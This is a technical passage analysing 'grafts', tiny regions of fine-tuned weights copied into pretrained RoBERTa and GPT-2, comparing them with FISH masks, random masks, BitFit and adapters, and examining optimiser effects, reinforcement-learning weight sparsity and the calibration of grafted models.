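On SST-2, the graft and the fine-tuned model have almost the same accuracy but disagree on 4.7% of the sentences. By the same arithmetic, the graft corrects the fine-tuned model's errors on 2.4% of the sentences and introduces new errors on 2.3%. On MR, it corrects 2.9% and introduces errors on 3.5%. The split is less certain for tasks with three or more labels, such as MNLI, because both models can be wrong in different ways.

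Two accurate models must agree fairly often, since both are usually right. With accuracies of 88.0% and 84.7%, two models would agree on about 76% of the inputs if their mistakes were unrelated, and on at most 96.7%, because the difference in accuracy forces some disagreement. The graft's agreement of 88.9% is well above 76% and clearly below the maximum.

The overlap in mistakes is more informative. The fine-tuned model gets 12.0% of the QNLI inputs wrong, and the grafted model gives the same wrong answer on about two thirds of those. If the mistakes were unrelated, it would do so on only 15% of them. The mask search normally uses the correct labels, so it doesn't reward copying the fine-tuned model's errors. But some questions are hard for almost any model, and the two models would share errors on those even if they worked quite differently. A better baseline would be the agreement between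 two ordinary fine-tuning runs on different samples of the data, which Panigrahi and colleagues do not report. Without it, one can't tell whether a graft resembles its own fine-tuned model any more closely than a second fine-tuned model would.

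## The learned region compared with other choices of weights

A graft locates a skill only if most other sets of weights of the same size would not transfer it. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also copied fine-tuned weights chosen in simpler ways, and those grafts did worse, usually by a wide margin. But when researchers train a small set of weights instead of copying it, even random sets often do well.

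### Copying other sets of weights

The simplest alternative to a learned region is the set of weights that changed most during fine-tuning. Small learned regions were far more accurate than small regions chosen this way, but the advantage shrank as the regions grew.

Copying a random region does little, even at 1% of the weights. Accuracy on QNLI stays at chance, and accuracy on the three other tasks in this experiment is at most two points higher than with a random 0.01%. The straight-line estimate from the mask search explains why. It approximates the effect of fine-tuning as the sum of g_i δ_i over all the weights, and a random 1% of the weights contributes about 1% of that sum.

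A stronger alternative is the FISH mask, which Sung, Nair and Raffel proposed in 2021. It picks the weights with the highest Fisher information, meaning those where a small change would alter the model's output probabilities the most. Sung and colleagues designed it to choose which weights to train, and it uses only the pretrained model, not the fine-tuned one. Panigrahi and colleagues used it to choose which fine-tuned values to copy. The table gives the 4096-shot results for regions containing 0.01% of the weights.

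| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned region | FISH mask | Random region | Overlap of learned region and FISH mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 9.2% |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 7.6% |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 8.1% |
| QQP (F1) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 11.4% |

On SST-2, the FISH mask does nearly as well as the learned region. If the random-region score again stands in for the pretrained model's, the FISH mask recovers 90% of the gain from fine-tuning on SST-2, but only 54% on AG News, 39% on QNLI and 19% on QQP. Its results also vary between runs by around 9 points on QNLI and 10 on QQP.

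The average gap between the two methods falls from 12.8 points when the regions contain 0.01% of the weights to 4.6 points at 0.1%, then rises to 7.6 points at 1%. Panigrahi and colleagues say that the gap shrinks as the regions grow, and the rise at 1% may be noise. It comes mainly from AG News, where the FISH mask's accuracy falls to 71.8%, with a spread of 13 points between runs.

The overlap column gives the number of weights in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Panigrahi and colleagues call the overlap minimal and put it below 10%, although the QQP figure is slightly higher. But two random regions of 8,500 weights would share about one weight, while two regions of that size with an 8.1% overlap share roughly 1,300. A weight's sensitivity before fine-tuning therefore weakly predicts whether it will end up in the learned region.

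These results are consistent with what each method measures. The mask search uses the product g_i δ_i, while ranking by movement uses only δ_i. The FISH mask uses the average squared gradient and ignores δ_i, which doesn't exist yet when the mask is chosen. Squaring also removes the gradient's sign, so the FISH mask can't separate helpful changes from harmful ones.

Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues combine sensitivity and movement without a mask search in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025). They score each weight by multiplying its squared change by a running average of its squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser already stores, and return the low-scoring weights to their pretrained values. They tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights. In a version trained to follow precise instructions, they kept 1–5%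 of the changes, and their rule beat choosing the weights that had moved most by 10 to 16 points on IFEval, a test of that ability. The choice of weights still mattered even though these regions take up at least a hundred times the share of the network that the 2023 regions did.

### Copying only biases, or zeroing the rest

BitFit, which trains only the biases, reaches 87.8% on QNLI, compared with 88.0% for full fine-tuning. However, Panigrahi and colleagues found that copying only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model onto the pretrained one works poorly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the changes to the biases evidently account for only part of the improvement.

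Panigrahi and colleagues also tried setting the other weights to zero, as one would with a lottery ticket. Without re-training, this failed too, even when they kept 90% of the fine-tuned weights. The copied weights are useful only when the rest of the network keeps its pretrained values.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang's learned masks removed up to 40% of BERT's pretrained weights with little loss, so removing 10% of a network's weights doesn't always cause this failure. The results may differ because the searches removed different weights. If the 2023 search again started from the weights that changed most in fine-tuning, it would have tended to zero those that barely changed, and many of those could be essential to what the model learned in pretraining.

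### Re-training the region

Panigrahi and colleagues also re-trained the learned region, starting from the pretrained weights. The next table compares the result with the graft, BitFit, and the smallest adapters they tested. The percentages in the headings give the number of trained or copied values as a share of the network.

| Task | Graft (0.01%) | Re-trained region (0.01%) | Adapters (0.025%) | BitFit (0.1%) |
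|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| AG News | 91.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| QNLI | 84.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| QQP (F1) | 76.3 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 |

Re-training makes no real difference on SST-2 and AG News. It adds 2.7 points on QNLI, which closes most of the gap to full fine-tuning, and 1.8 points on QQP. An improvement is not surprising, because the values in a graft were learned while millions of other weights were also changing, and grafting undoes those other changes. Re-training lets the optimiser find values that suit a network whose other weights stay fixed.

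Panigrahi and colleagues take the good accuracy after re-training as a sign that the region forms a meaningful sub-network. That conclusion needs a comparison with re-trained random regions, but they copied random regions without re-training any. If a random region of 8,500 weights could also be trained to 87% on QNLI, the re-training result would not be evidence that the learned region is special.

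The nearest comparisons in the paper are BitFit and the adapters, which match or beat the re-trained region on all four tasks without a mask search. They are only a rough substitute for the control, because they train 2.5 to 10 times as many values and the adapters add new weights to the network. However, the model's confidence matches its accuracy better with the region than with either of them.

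Comparing the weights themselves would also have been informative. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on models where reinforcement learning had left more than 70% of the weights unchanged. Re-training only the weights that had changed produced almost the same weight values, as well as similar accuracy. That test is easier to pass than one on a 0.01% region, because the frozen weights would hardly have moved anyway. Finding nearly the same values twice in a region that small would be much stronger evidence that full fine-tuning relies on those weights in the same way.

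### Training almost any small set of weights

Several later papers report versions of the missing control on other models. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports training only a random set of weights in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. In the 13-billion-weight version, training 0.001% of the weights came within 2% of the performance from training 0.1%. In general, training a random set of weights performed about as well as established methods.

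The learning rate had to be much higher than usual, up to 0.1 for the smallest masks, presumably because a few weights must each change more to have the same effect as millions changing together. Someone who re-trained a random region of RoBERTa as a control, but at the usual learning rate, might see it fail and wrongly conclude that the learned region was special.

In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) propose the Universal Winning-Slice Hypothesis to explain why such training works. A slice is a block of neighbouring rows or columns in one weight matrix. They argue that training any sufficiently wide slice of a pretrained network improves performance on a new task, and that training a small set of slices across the layers can match full fine-tuning.

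The argument has two parts. First, when they divided RoBERTa-base's matrices into slices, the slices had very similar spectra (the sizes of their main directions of variation), so none was much weaker than the rest. Second, pretraining has already given the network features that separate the right answers from the wrong ones, mostly along a few directions. Close to the pretrained weights, a small change u to the slice M has roughly this effect on the output f:

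f(θ_pre + u) ≈ f(θ_pre) + J_M u

where J_M holds the slopes of the output with respect to the weights in the slice. If J_M covers the few directions that the task needs, the optimiser can find a suitable u.

The same equation shows why a random region can be trainable and still make a useless graft. Training can set u to any values, but a graft must use the values that full fine-tuning left in those positions, and in a random region those add up to almost nothing.

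Kowsher and colleagues count a slice as a "local winner" if training it lowers the loss at all, so this part of the hypothesis should hold for nearly any set of weights that affects the output. The claim about matching full fine-tuning is much stronger and depends on their experiments. With 83,000 trainable weights in RoBERTa-base, they averaged 84.8% across eight GLUE tasks, the same as full fine-tuning. The position of the slice changed accuracy by no more than about a point. Slices that a pruning method rated as unimportant did about as well as those it rated as important.

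However, 83,000 weights is about ten times the size of a 2023 region, and the slice also moves during training, usually every 500 steps. Kowsher and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 moves in total, so a full run can change between 0.5 and 0.9 million weights. Models trained with a fixed slice scored about one point lower on average. In separate tests, Kowsher and colleagues trained scattered random weights instead of slices, using 10% of RoBERTa's weights and 1% of the weights in larger language models.

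Kowsher and colleagues also confirmed that a slice needs the rest of the network. They set the smallest of the frozen weights to zero and then trained the slice. Accuracy fell only a little when they removed up to 20–30% of the frozen weights, but steeply once they removed 60% or more.

Random sets also do well in reinforcement learning. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tests 20 random masks, each containing 1% of the weights, on two small Qwen2.5 models. Nearly all matched or beat full training on tasks such as school mathematics, though any two masks shared almost no weights. The paper concludes that no single subnetwork is privileged for this kind of training.

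The choice of weights can still matter. In *Super-Tuning*, Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026) compared several ways of choosing weights, training the same number each time on arithmetic problems. The table gives each method's average accuracy on six tests, from a single run.

| Weights trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 23.1 |
| Largest gradients | 45.8 | 76.3 |
| Random | 54.1 | 77.8 |
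| Smallest pretrained values | 59.3 | 79.0 |
| All | 65.7 | 74.9 |

The best and worst ways of choosing a subset are 13.5 points apart in the smaller model but only 2.7 points apart in the larger one, and that smaller gap could be partly noise. In both models, random weights also beat those with the largest gradients. In the 2023 grafts, however, the FISH mask, which is also based on gradients, easily beat random regions. So a rule that works well for choosing which weights to copy can work poorly for choosing which to train.

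In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) suggest why the smallest weights train well. They argue that large weights tend to hold what the model learned in pretraining, so leaving them alone is safer, and that small weights tolerate higher learning rates. They also found that large gradients often fall on small weights, both in BERT and in an image model. The overlap is only partial, since the smallest 10% of the image model's weights did not include all of the 0.001% with the largest gradients.

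Together, these experiments seriously weaken the "meaningful sub-network" interpretation of the re-training result. They don't refute it, because none of them trained as few as 8,500 weights. Even 0.001% of OPT-13B is about 130,000 weights. At the size of the 2023 regions, a learned choice could still have a large advantage over a random one. The experiments don't affect the evidence from copying, which concerns the changes that fine-tuning made.

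### Where the learned regions lie

For most tasks, the learned regions in RoBERTa-base are concentrated in the middle layers. AG News is an exception. Most of the selected weights belong to three parts of the network:

- The value matrices of the attention step. Attention lets each word draw on other words in the text. The query and key matrices determine which words it draws on, and the value matrix determines what information it receives.
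- The first of the two matrices in each feed-forward part, which processes each word separately.
- LayerNorm, the normalisation step, whose weights rescale and shift each feature of a word's internal representation.

The first two make up about 41% of the weights that could enter a region, so a random region would also have many weights there. But LayerNorm has only about 37,000 weights, so a random region of 8,500 would include just three or four of them. LayerNorm is probably prominent because each of its weights acts on a whole feature, while a weight in a matrix affects only the link between one feature and another. The selected LayerNorm weights are spread evenly across the layers for every task, while the pattern across layers for the other two parts varies by task.

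This suggests a stricter control for the re-training experiment. The control would use random weights from the same layers and parts of the network, in the same proportions as the learned region. If those weights trained equally well, the learned region's advantage would come from its general location rather than from the individual weights chosen.

Mahdavinia and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B when they kept the 40% of weight changes that ranked highest on their combined score. The middle layers kept the most changes. The value matrices and the output matrices, which combine the results of attention, also kept a large share, while the early and late query and key matrices mostly went back to their pretrained values. In a version trained on mathematics, 82% of the changes in the fifth layer's value matrix survived, compared with 1% of those in the first layer's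 query matrix.

Ranking weights by movement alone would have kept 42% and about 30% of those changes. The query and key matrices had moved the most, and the value and output matrices the least. In this model, the weights that moved most are a poor guide even to which part of the network matters.

The location of the learned region also depends on the skill. The mathematics version kept more changes in the query and key matrices than the version trained to follow precise instructions, often twice as many. The instruction-following version kept more in the feed-forward parts of the last nine layers. Mahdavinia and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends more on relating words to one another, which attention does.

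Even so, training doesn't have to target the weights where full fine-tuning makes its useful changes. Kowsher and colleagues trained only slices of RoBERTa-base's value matrices in some runs, and only slices of its query and key matrices in others. At the smallest number of trained weights the two setups had in common, their scores differed by at most half a point on SST-2, QQP, QNLI and MRPC. At larger matched numbers, the query and key slices usually did better, by almost 4 points in one comparison on QQP.

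## Which fine-tuned models contain a small working region

The 0.01% regions described so far came from RoBERTa models fine-tuned with SGD on prompts, using at most 4,096 examples per class. Panigrahi and colleagues varied each of these conditions and still found small working regions in most cases, but not when they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimiser for large language models.

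### The failure with AdamW

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with AdamW on SST-2 and on QNLI, then searched for regions of various sizes. On both tasks, small grafts were much less accurate than those from models fine-tuned with SGD. The two optimisers reach similar accuracy when the embedding table is frozen, so poor fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference.

Adding a penalty during fine-tuning brought the small regions back. With the penalty, the optimiser minimises

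L(θ) + λ Σ |θ_i − θ_pre,i|, with λ = 0.001

The added term, an ℓ1 penalty, pulls each weight back towards its pretrained value with the same force, λ, however far the weight has moved. Moving a weight reduces the total loss only if the task loss falls by more than 0.001 per unit of movement, so most weights should stay at or very near their pretrained values. A penalty on the squared change would leave many small changes, because its pull weakens as a weight gets close to its pretrained value.

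A strength of 0.001 is large here because the penalty sums over 85 million weights. If every weight moved by 0.00001, about one AdamW step at a common fine-tuning learning rate, the penalty would be 0.85, which is more than the 0.69 loss of a model that guesses between two labels with even odds.

The penalised model is therefore a substantially different model. Its success shows that AdamW training with a penalty can confine a skill to a small region, but not that ordinary AdamW fine-tuning does so. Panigrahi and colleagues report only this one penalty strength and leave a fuller study to later work.

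### Why the optimiser could matter

SGD changes the weights by

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η g_t

where η is the learning rate and g_t is the slope of the loss at step t. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the slope and one of its square:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η m_t / (√v_t + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also corrects the averages early in training and shrinks all the weights slightly. Dividing by √v_t removes most of the effect of the slope's size. If one weight has a slope of 1 and another a slope of 0.001, SGD's first step moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second, while AdamW's moves both by about η.

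AdamW could spread the useful change over many more weights than SGD. The mask search relies on the product g_i δ_i, the estimated effect of copying weight i, where g_i is the slope of the loss and δ_i is the weight's change during fine-tuning. After one SGD step from the pretrained weights with learning rate η, δ_i = −η g_i, so the product is −η g_i². After one AdamW step, δ_i is about −η if the slope is positive and +η if it is negative, so the product is about −η |g_i|. Squaring the slopes, as in the SGD case, gives the steepest ones a much larger share of the total.

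Suppose one weight in 10,000 has a slope 100 times as steep as each of the others. Under SGD, that weight accounts for 10,000 / (10,000 + 9,999), or about half, of the estimated improvement. Under AdamW, it accounts for only 100 / (100 + 9,999), or about 1%, and a region would need about half of all the weights to account for half of the improvement.

This possible explanation has not been tested. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and AdamW moves a weight very little if its slope keeps changing sign, because m_t then stays close to zero. We also can't tell from the one-step calculation what the AdamW models in the 2023 experiment looked like.

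The total distance the weights move during fine-tuning may also affect whether a model contains a small working region. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a few labelled images per class. With one image per class, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's, depending on the dataset. Across six datasets and several training-set sizes, Adam's average accuracy was 14.5%. Lowering its learning rate to make its first step the same size as SGD's raised accuracy to 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for SGD.

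In CLIP, most of Adam's disadvantage disappeared without any change to how it divides a step among the weights. The AdamW-trained RoBERTa models had no such collapse in accuracy, but they may have moved much further from the pretrained weights than the SGD models. If so, a few copied values might work badly without the many other changes around them. The ℓ1 penalty reduces both how widely the changes are spread and how far the weights move, so its success fits either explanation. Repeating the AdamW experiment with the total distance matched to SGD's would help distinguish the two explanations.

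### The exception with eight tasks

AdamW did produce small working regions when Panigrahi and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on eight tasks at once. They found a region for each task that worked on that task and on closely related ones, and training with an ℓ1 penalty made no clear difference. They speculate that training a model to do well on several tasks makes its skills more localised.

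The exception counts against the idea that AdamW's scaling alone prevents small regions, because AdamW scales its steps in the same way however many tasks it trains on. But the eight-task searches also began from an empty mask, while the single-task searches normally began from the weights that had moved most. Those weights may be a poor place to start, since AdamW largely evens out how far weights move. Some of the single-task failure could therefore come from the search rather than from the absence of a good region. A simple way to check would be to run the single-task search from an empty mask.

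### A standard output layer

A model can contain a small working region even if it was fine-tuned without prompts. Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa in the standard way, adding a new linear output layer that takes as input the network's representation of a marker at the start of the text. They found that small grafts worked as well with this method as with prompt-based fine-tuning.

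The grafted model presumably keeps all of the new output layer's trained weights. That layer has only about 1,500 weights for a two-label task, but a linear layer on top of good pretrained features can solve part of a task by itself. The fair baseline for the graft is therefore the pretrained network with the trained output layer attached.

### Larger training sets

The region grew with more training data, but less than the data did. Panigrahi and colleagues raised the limit from 4,096 to 50,000 examples per class and merged four small sentiment datasets (SST-2, MR, CR and MPQA) into one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

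| Task | Fine-tuned | Graft, 0.03% | Graft, 0.06% | Graft, 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| AG News | 92.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| QNLI | 91.8 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| SNLI | 88.6 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The 0.03% grafts keep at least 96.8% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On QNLI, where the pretrained model starts at chance, they recover about 93% of the gain from fine-tuning.

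The extra data improved both the fine-tuned and the grafted models. On QNLI, the fine-tuned model gained 3.8 points over its 4096-shot score, and the graft gained 4.2. A larger region alone would not have produced the graft's gain, since a 0.05% region from the 4096-shot model reached only 86.0%. So most of the skill gained from more data also fits into a small region.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that each task has an "intrinsic dimensionality", the number of adjustable values it needs regardless of how much data is available. The experiment supports this only weakly. The region tripled in size to 0.03%, while the limit on examples rose twelvefold. But the mask search also ran for ten times as many epochs, so the tripling may reflect the longer search rather than the needs of the task. The sentiment data also grew much less than twelvefold, because the four datasets have at most 10,000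 training examples each.

### GPT-2 small

The evidence from GPT-2 small is weaker than that from RoBERTa. Panigrahi and colleagues used regions of up to 0.05%, or about 42,500 weights, five times the size of the RoBERTa regions. The table gives the 4096-shot results in percent.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Grafted | Share of fine-tuned score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
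| CR | 87.3 | 88.5 | 101.4 | 92.8 |
| MR | 86.7 | 86.0 | 99.2 | 91.6 |
| MPQA | 88.4 | 88.1 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| AG News | 92.2 | 88.6 | 96.1 | 91.9 |
| Subj | 95.8 | 93.5 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| QNLI | 81.9 | 79.8 | 97.4 | 87.8 |
| SNLI | 80.7 | 76.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| MNLI | 72.3 | 67.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 |
| RTE | 66.7 | 65.7 | 98.5 | 79.6 |
| MRPC (F1) | 85.2 | 80.3 | 94.2 | 82.9 |
| QQP (F1) | 76.1 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 87.4 |

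Panigrahi and colleagues report that the grafts recover more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance, but three tasks are below that threshold. SNLI and MRPC are below it by about half a point, which is within the variation between runs, and MNLI is below it by 1.1 points. Random guessing gets a third of the MNLI answers right, so the MNLI graft recovers at most about 88% of the gain from fine-tuning.

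On MRPC, the graft's F1 of 80.3 is slightly below the score of about 81 from always answering "equivalent". The fine-tuned GPT-2 beats that constant answer by only about four points, and the graft loses that entire advantage.

In the 64-shot setting, the fine-tuned GPT-2 barely learns some of the two-text tasks. It scores 53.9% on QNLI and 51.8% on RTE, both close to chance, so a graft that matches those scores shows very little. Its scores on SNLI and MNLI are somewhat above chance, and the grafts for those tasks keep 90% and 94% of the fine-tuned scores.

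Panigrahi and colleagues say that GPT-2 needs a larger region than RoBERTa, and they link this to GPT-2's lower test accuracy. The two models also differ in how they process text, their pretraining data and their prompts, so the comparison can't establish why the region sizes differ. Small regions are not unique to RoBERTa, and He and colleagues later reported grafts in CLIP and in GPT2-XL, a much larger version of GPT-2.

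### Reinforcement learning and the number of changed weights

The choice of optimiser also strongly affects how many stored weights change in reinforcement learning. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They compared SGD, AdamW and two intermediate optimisers. SGD with momentum averages the slopes over time, while RMSProp has AdamW's per-weight scaling but no momentum.

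| Optimiser | Momentum | Per-weight scaling | Weights changed, Qwen3-8B | Weights changed, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | no | no | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| SGD with momentum | yes | no | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| RMSProp | no | yes | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| AdamW | yes | yes | 8.7% | 8.9% |

The per-weight scaling accounts for nearly all of the difference, and the extra changes under AdamW did little to improve accuracy. On six tests with the longer limit on answer length, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% after SGD and 69.5% after AdamW. SGD's changes also lay in fewer directions than AdamW's, with less than a third as many needed to capture 99% of the change in a weight matrix (measured by its squared singular values).

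The pattern fits the idea that AdamW spreads its changes widely. However, these are counts of stored values, and rounding can hide small changes.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, worked out the effect for bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which most of these models run. A weight w has to change by roughly |w|/256 before its stored value changes, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical reinforcement learning rate of 0.000003, one Adam step usually moves a weight by about 0.000003, and by 0.00003 at most. The weight would therefore need around 26 ordinary steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changed.

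In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step, but about 99% of the 16-bit weights didn't change. The training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which is precise enough for small changes to add up, so many more weights change over a full run.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that rounding also explains much of the gap between SGD and AdamW. Under SGD, a weight with a small gradient gets updates so small that it rounds back to its old value, and AdamW's scaling enlarges those updates. This is a conjecture, although the results for all four optimisers are consistent with it.

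*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested rounding most directly, by repeating its training in 32-bit precision. The resulting models performed identically but no longer had unchanged weights.

Rounding also distorts where changes appear to happen. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning leaves the normalisation weights almost untouched, while these weights were prominent in the 2023 grafts. A likely reason is that normalisation weights are often close to 1, where a stored value changes only after the weight moves by about 0.004, which takes more than a thousand Adam steps at the learning rate above.

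Besides rounding, the pretrained network's structure influences which weights move far enough to register. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. In another experiment, they rearranged the weights of selected layers before training, without changing the model's behaviour, and the overlap in those layers fell to the chance level.

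How many weights change also depends on the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that 91.2% of a model's weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers. Preference tuning on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. So part of the usual difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning comes from how familiar the training text is to the model.

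### Few changed values and few necessary changes

Even an exact count of changed weights doesn't show how many of the changes are necessary, because many may contribute nothing. A model with many changed weights can still contain a small working region, as the RoBERTa grafts show.

The number of changed weights also doesn't always track the model's skill during training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that in a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the share of changed weights kept growing while accuracy went up and down.

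Shenfeld and colleagues' result suggests that the smallest changes are dispensable, since the 16-bit model did just as well without them. This evidence is indirect, because the model was trained separately at each precision and the optimiser could have found different solutions. Re-training only the changed weights is a more direct test. When Mukherjee and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper, using a method called PRIME, the re-trained model scored 72.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run. But the re-trained weights made up roughly a fifth of the network, thousands of times the share in one of the 2023 regions.

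The Qwen3-8B model trained with SGD looks much more like a 2023 graft, since only 0.01% of its weights, or about 800,000, count as changed. However, the count ignores differences smaller than 0.00001, and the stored value of a small weight can change by less than that. To test the changed weights as a graft, one would have to reset all the others to their exact earlier values and test the model again, but Mukherjee and colleagues tested only the trained models.

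For large models trained with Adam-type optimisers, the closest evidence from copying weights is still Mahdavinia and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 8B, where the regions were much larger, at 1–5% of the weights.

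## Calibration of the grafted model

A classifier attaches a probability to each answer. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafts are much better calibrated but slightly less accurate than the fine-tuned models they come from. However, they did not compare grafting with simpler ways to improve calibration, the best known of which does not reduce accuracy.

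### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(the answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

No finite test set can check this for every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

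ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, out of n in total.

Suppose a model labels 100 sentences, which fall into two confidence bins. In the first bin, of 80 sentences, its average confidence is 95% and it gets 68 right, or 85%. In the second, of 20, its average confidence is 60% and it gets 13 right, or 65%. The ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 percentage points. With a single bin for all 100 sentences, accuracy would be 81%, average confidence 88%, and the ECE 7 points, because underconfidence on the 20 sentences would cancel part of the overconfidence on the 80.

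Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited test data, binning can understate calibration error but never overstate it. For one image model, 15 bins gave an error of about 2 points, when the true error was at least twice that. Panigrahi and colleagues used Guo and colleagues' code but don't say how many bins they used, so small differences between their results and those in other papers mean little.

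A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. On SST-2, a graft of randomly chosen weights has a lower ECE than the fully fine-tuned model (4.7 versus 7.4), but its accuracy is 14.5 points lower.

### Results for RoBERTa and GPT-2

The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, of the fine-tuned RoBERTa models and their 0.01% grafts. The 4096-shot figure for the Subj graft is calculated from the group average.

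| Task | Fine-tuned, 4096-shot | Grafted, 4096-shot | Reduction | Fine-tuned, 64-shot | Grafted, 64-shot | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 58% | 9.7 | 7.8 | 20% |
| CR | 8.0 | 5.0 | 38% | 8.2 | 5.7 | 30% |
| MR | 9.0 | 1.5 | 83% | 22.9 | 10.8 | 53% |
| MPQA | 10.5 | 3.3 | 69% | 14.2 | 11.4 | 20% |
| AG News | 6.8 | 0.9 | 87% | 10.1 | 7.1 | 30% |
| Subj | 3.0 | about 1.2 | about 60% | 5.9 | 2.6 | 56% |
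| TREC | – | – | – | 6.1 | 4.8 | 21% |
| **Average of one-text tasks** | 7.5 | 2.5 | 67% | 11.0 | 7.2 | 35% |
| QNLI | 10.2 | 1.0 | 90% | 21.1 | 12.3 | 42% |
| SNLI | 10.6 | 1.1 | 90% | 20.8 | 14.4 | 31% |
| MNLI | 14.8 | 1.5 | 90% | 29.5 | 20.4 | 31% |
| RTE | 20.2 | 8.5 | 58% | 31.0 | 21.5 | 31% |
| MRPC | 13.0 | 6.2 | 52% | 22.9 | 19.1 | 17% |
| QQP | 10.1 | 3.5 | 65% | 26.5 | 17.3 | 35% |
| **Average of two-text tasks** | 13.2 | 3.6 | 73% | 25.3 | 17.5 | 31% |

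Panigrahi and colleagues report that grafts that lose less than 5% of the accuracy reduce ECE by 40–90%. In the 4096-shot setting, every task falls in that range except CR, which narrowly misses it. In the 64-shot setting, only MR, Subj and QNLI reach 40%, and the MR figure is doubtful. The reported ECE of the fine-tuned MR model is 22.9, but its error rate is 15.0%, and an overconfident model's ECE can't be higher than its error rate. The MRPC entry has the same value and the same spread between runs, so one was probably copied over the other by mistake. If the fine-tuned MR model's true ECE is at most 15, grafting reduced it by no more than 28%.

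Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 5 points by chance on RTE's usual 277 test pairs, if they were spread evenly over eight bins. The RTE graft may therefore be better calibrated than its ECE of 8.5 suggests. The same calculation gives about 1 point for QNLI's roughly 5,400 test questions, so the QNLI graft's ECE of 1.0 is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get.

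Grafting still improves calibration with up to 50,000 training examples per class. The 0.03% grafts reduce ECE from 9.3 to 2.7 on the merged sentiment data, from 6.1 to 0.8 on AG News, from 5.5 to 1.2 on QNLI and from 5.1 to 1.4 on SNLI. Quadrupling the size of the grafted region changes these figures by less than a point.

GPT-2 small shows a similar but weaker pattern. With 4096-shot training and regions of up to 0.05%, average ECE falls from 6.1 to 2.9 on one-text tasks and from 13.9 to 6.6 on two-text tasks. Reductions on individual tasks range from 38% to 79%. With 64-shot training, the MNLI graft answers only 42.2% of examples correctly and has an ECE of 30.7. If it is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 73%.

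### How overconfident the fine-tuned models are

If a model is 100% confident in every answer, its ECE equals its error rate. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models come close to this. On the ten 4096-shot tasks scored by accuracy, their ECE is 78% to 101% of their error rate. On SST-2, for example, the ECE is 7.4 and the error rate is 7.7%.

Panigrahi and colleagues plot the distribution of each QNLI model's confidence. The fine-tuned model's predictions cluster near 100%, while the graft's are spread over the whole range. If the fine-tuned model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is 98.2%, or 10.2 points above its accuracy. Even if it were completely certain of every correct answer, its confidence in its wrong answers would have to average 85%. The graft's average confidence must be within a point of its accuracy of 84.7%. Grafting therefore lowers average confidence by around 13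 points and accuracy by 3.3.

### Whether the small number of weights explains the benefit

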